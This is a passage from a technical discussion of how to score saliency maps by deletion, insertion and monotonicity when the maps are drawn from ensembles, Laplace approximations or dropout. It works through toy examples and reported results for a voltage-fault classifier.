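| (1, 0), from the first network | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1), from the second network | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the mean map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each map gets the best possible score on its own network and the worst possible score on the other. The averaged network relies equally on both features, so scores computed on it can't distinguish between the maps.

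An alternative is to score every sampled map on the network that produced it, which gives a distribution of scores instead of a single number. This could help show whether the maps differ because the networks rely on different pixels or because of noise, which the size of the spread alone does not reveal. If the maps differ widely but each scores well on its own network, the networks probably rely on different pixels. If the scores are poor, much of the spread may be noise. In the toy case both maps score 0.25 on their own networks, so the disagreement is real. Scoring each map on the other networks as well would show how far one network's explanation holds for the rest.

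Another design also uses the mean map, but measures how deletion and insertion change the average prediction of the networks. This is the natural choice for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, because Bykov and colleagues proved that for these methods the mean map is the explanation of the average prediction. Their proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation.

Scoring the mean map on each member and averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring it on the members' averaged output, because the area under an average curve is the average of the areas. In the first row of the table, for example, 0.25 and 0.75 average to 0.50. Keeping the separate scores takes no extra computation and shows whether the mean map fails badly for some members. With 100 networks and 100 deletion steps, either version takes about 10,000 forward passes per image, as does scoring every map on its own network.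 Scoring the mean map on only one network takes about 100.

A third design ranks pixels highly only if they have a high mean and a low relative spread. Suppose three of five networks give pixel B a contribution of 0.9 and the other two give it 0, while all five give a new pixel E a contribution of 0.3. The mean map puts B first (0.54 against 0.30). A map that discounts uncertain pixels heavily enough puts E first. Dividing each deletion score by the class score of the intact image gives:

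| Order of removal | Networks that use B | Networks that ignore B | Averaged network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B first | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| E first | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Removing B first gives the better deletion score on the averaged network. In a linear model, removing the largest average contributions first always gives that network's lowest possible deletion score, so discounting for uncertainty can only worsen the score or leave it unchanged. The cautious ranking has the better worst score across the individual networks, 0.63 against 0.75. To test whether the certain pixels matter to every plausible network, one should therefore report the worst member's score or a high percentile of the members' scores.

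### Faithfulness of the percentile maps for voltage faults

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi gave more detail about the test they ran on their voltage-fault classifier. Their maps come from occlusion instead of gradients, but the choice of ranking and network is the same. They used 150 waveforms, ten for each of 15 kinds of fault, and always measured the original, unsampled classifier's output for the class it had predicted from the intact waveform. They divided each waveform into ten one-cycle blocks of 64 points and ranked the blocks by their average score in the map. They used zero as the replacement value for both deletion and insertion.

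A third measure, monotonicity, is the rank correlation between the average score inside each window and the drop in probability when only that window is blanked out. A higher value is better. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi caution that it may favour occlusion maps, which are also produced by blanking out windows.

The table shows the main results. The Laplace rows use 100 draws from the whole-network approximation, and the dropout rows use 100 draws with dropout added after training.

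| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 0.309 | 0.487 | 0.224 |
| Laplace, mean | 0.322 | 0.484 | 0.208 |
| Laplace, 5th percentile | 0.327 | 0.486 | 0.129 |
| Laplace, 95th percentile | 0.343 | 0.481 | 0.160 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 0.341 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Ensemble of five, 5th percentile | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, mean | 0.328 | 0.484 | 0.225 |
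| Dropout, 5th percentile | 0.313 | 0.481 | 0.219 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.423 | 0.487 | 0.014 |

Insertion exceeds deletion in each row, and both tests use the same zero replacement, so every map does better than a random order. But Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested 18 summaries of distributions on this classifier, and all 18 had a higher (worse) average deletion score than the single map. The 5th percentile of the whole-network Laplace maps scored 0.017 higher on deletion than the single map in a paired comparison, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.015). Its monotonicity was 0.098 lower (p < 0.001). None of the differences in insertion was significant.

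The summaries may still describe their distributions well. The single map has an advantage in this test because it comes from the classifier whose output is measured, while the summaries describe a whole set of classifiers. The test does show that the deployed classifier's own map is more useful than a percentile map to someone who wants to know what that classifier used for its decision.

The differences are also small, partly because eight of the 15 kinds of fault include a disturbance that lasts for the whole waveform, so many orders of removal may work about equally well for them. In a separate comparison, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used a classifier trained with dropout and switched dropout off for scoring. The classifier's single map scored 0.318 on deletion, compared with 0.310 for the mean of the sampled maps and 0.320 for the 5th percentile. Neither difference was significant.

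LIME's results show why such comparisons have to use the same waveforms. Of its 150 maps, 86 were blank, so its average deletion score covers only the other 64 waveforms. That average, 0.469, looks much worse than the single occlusion map's 0.309, but on the same 64 waveforms LIME's score was 0.006 lower than the occlusion map's, which is no meaningful difference. The classifier evidently stays more confident when parts of these 64 waveforms are missing, much as the image network does with frogs.

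One could remove the home advantage by running the sampled classifiers on the same altered waveforms and averaging their outputs. The last-layer Laplace approximation would keep the computation as low as it does for occlusion, since the layers before the last one would need only one pass over the 20 versions of each waveform that deletion and insertion use.
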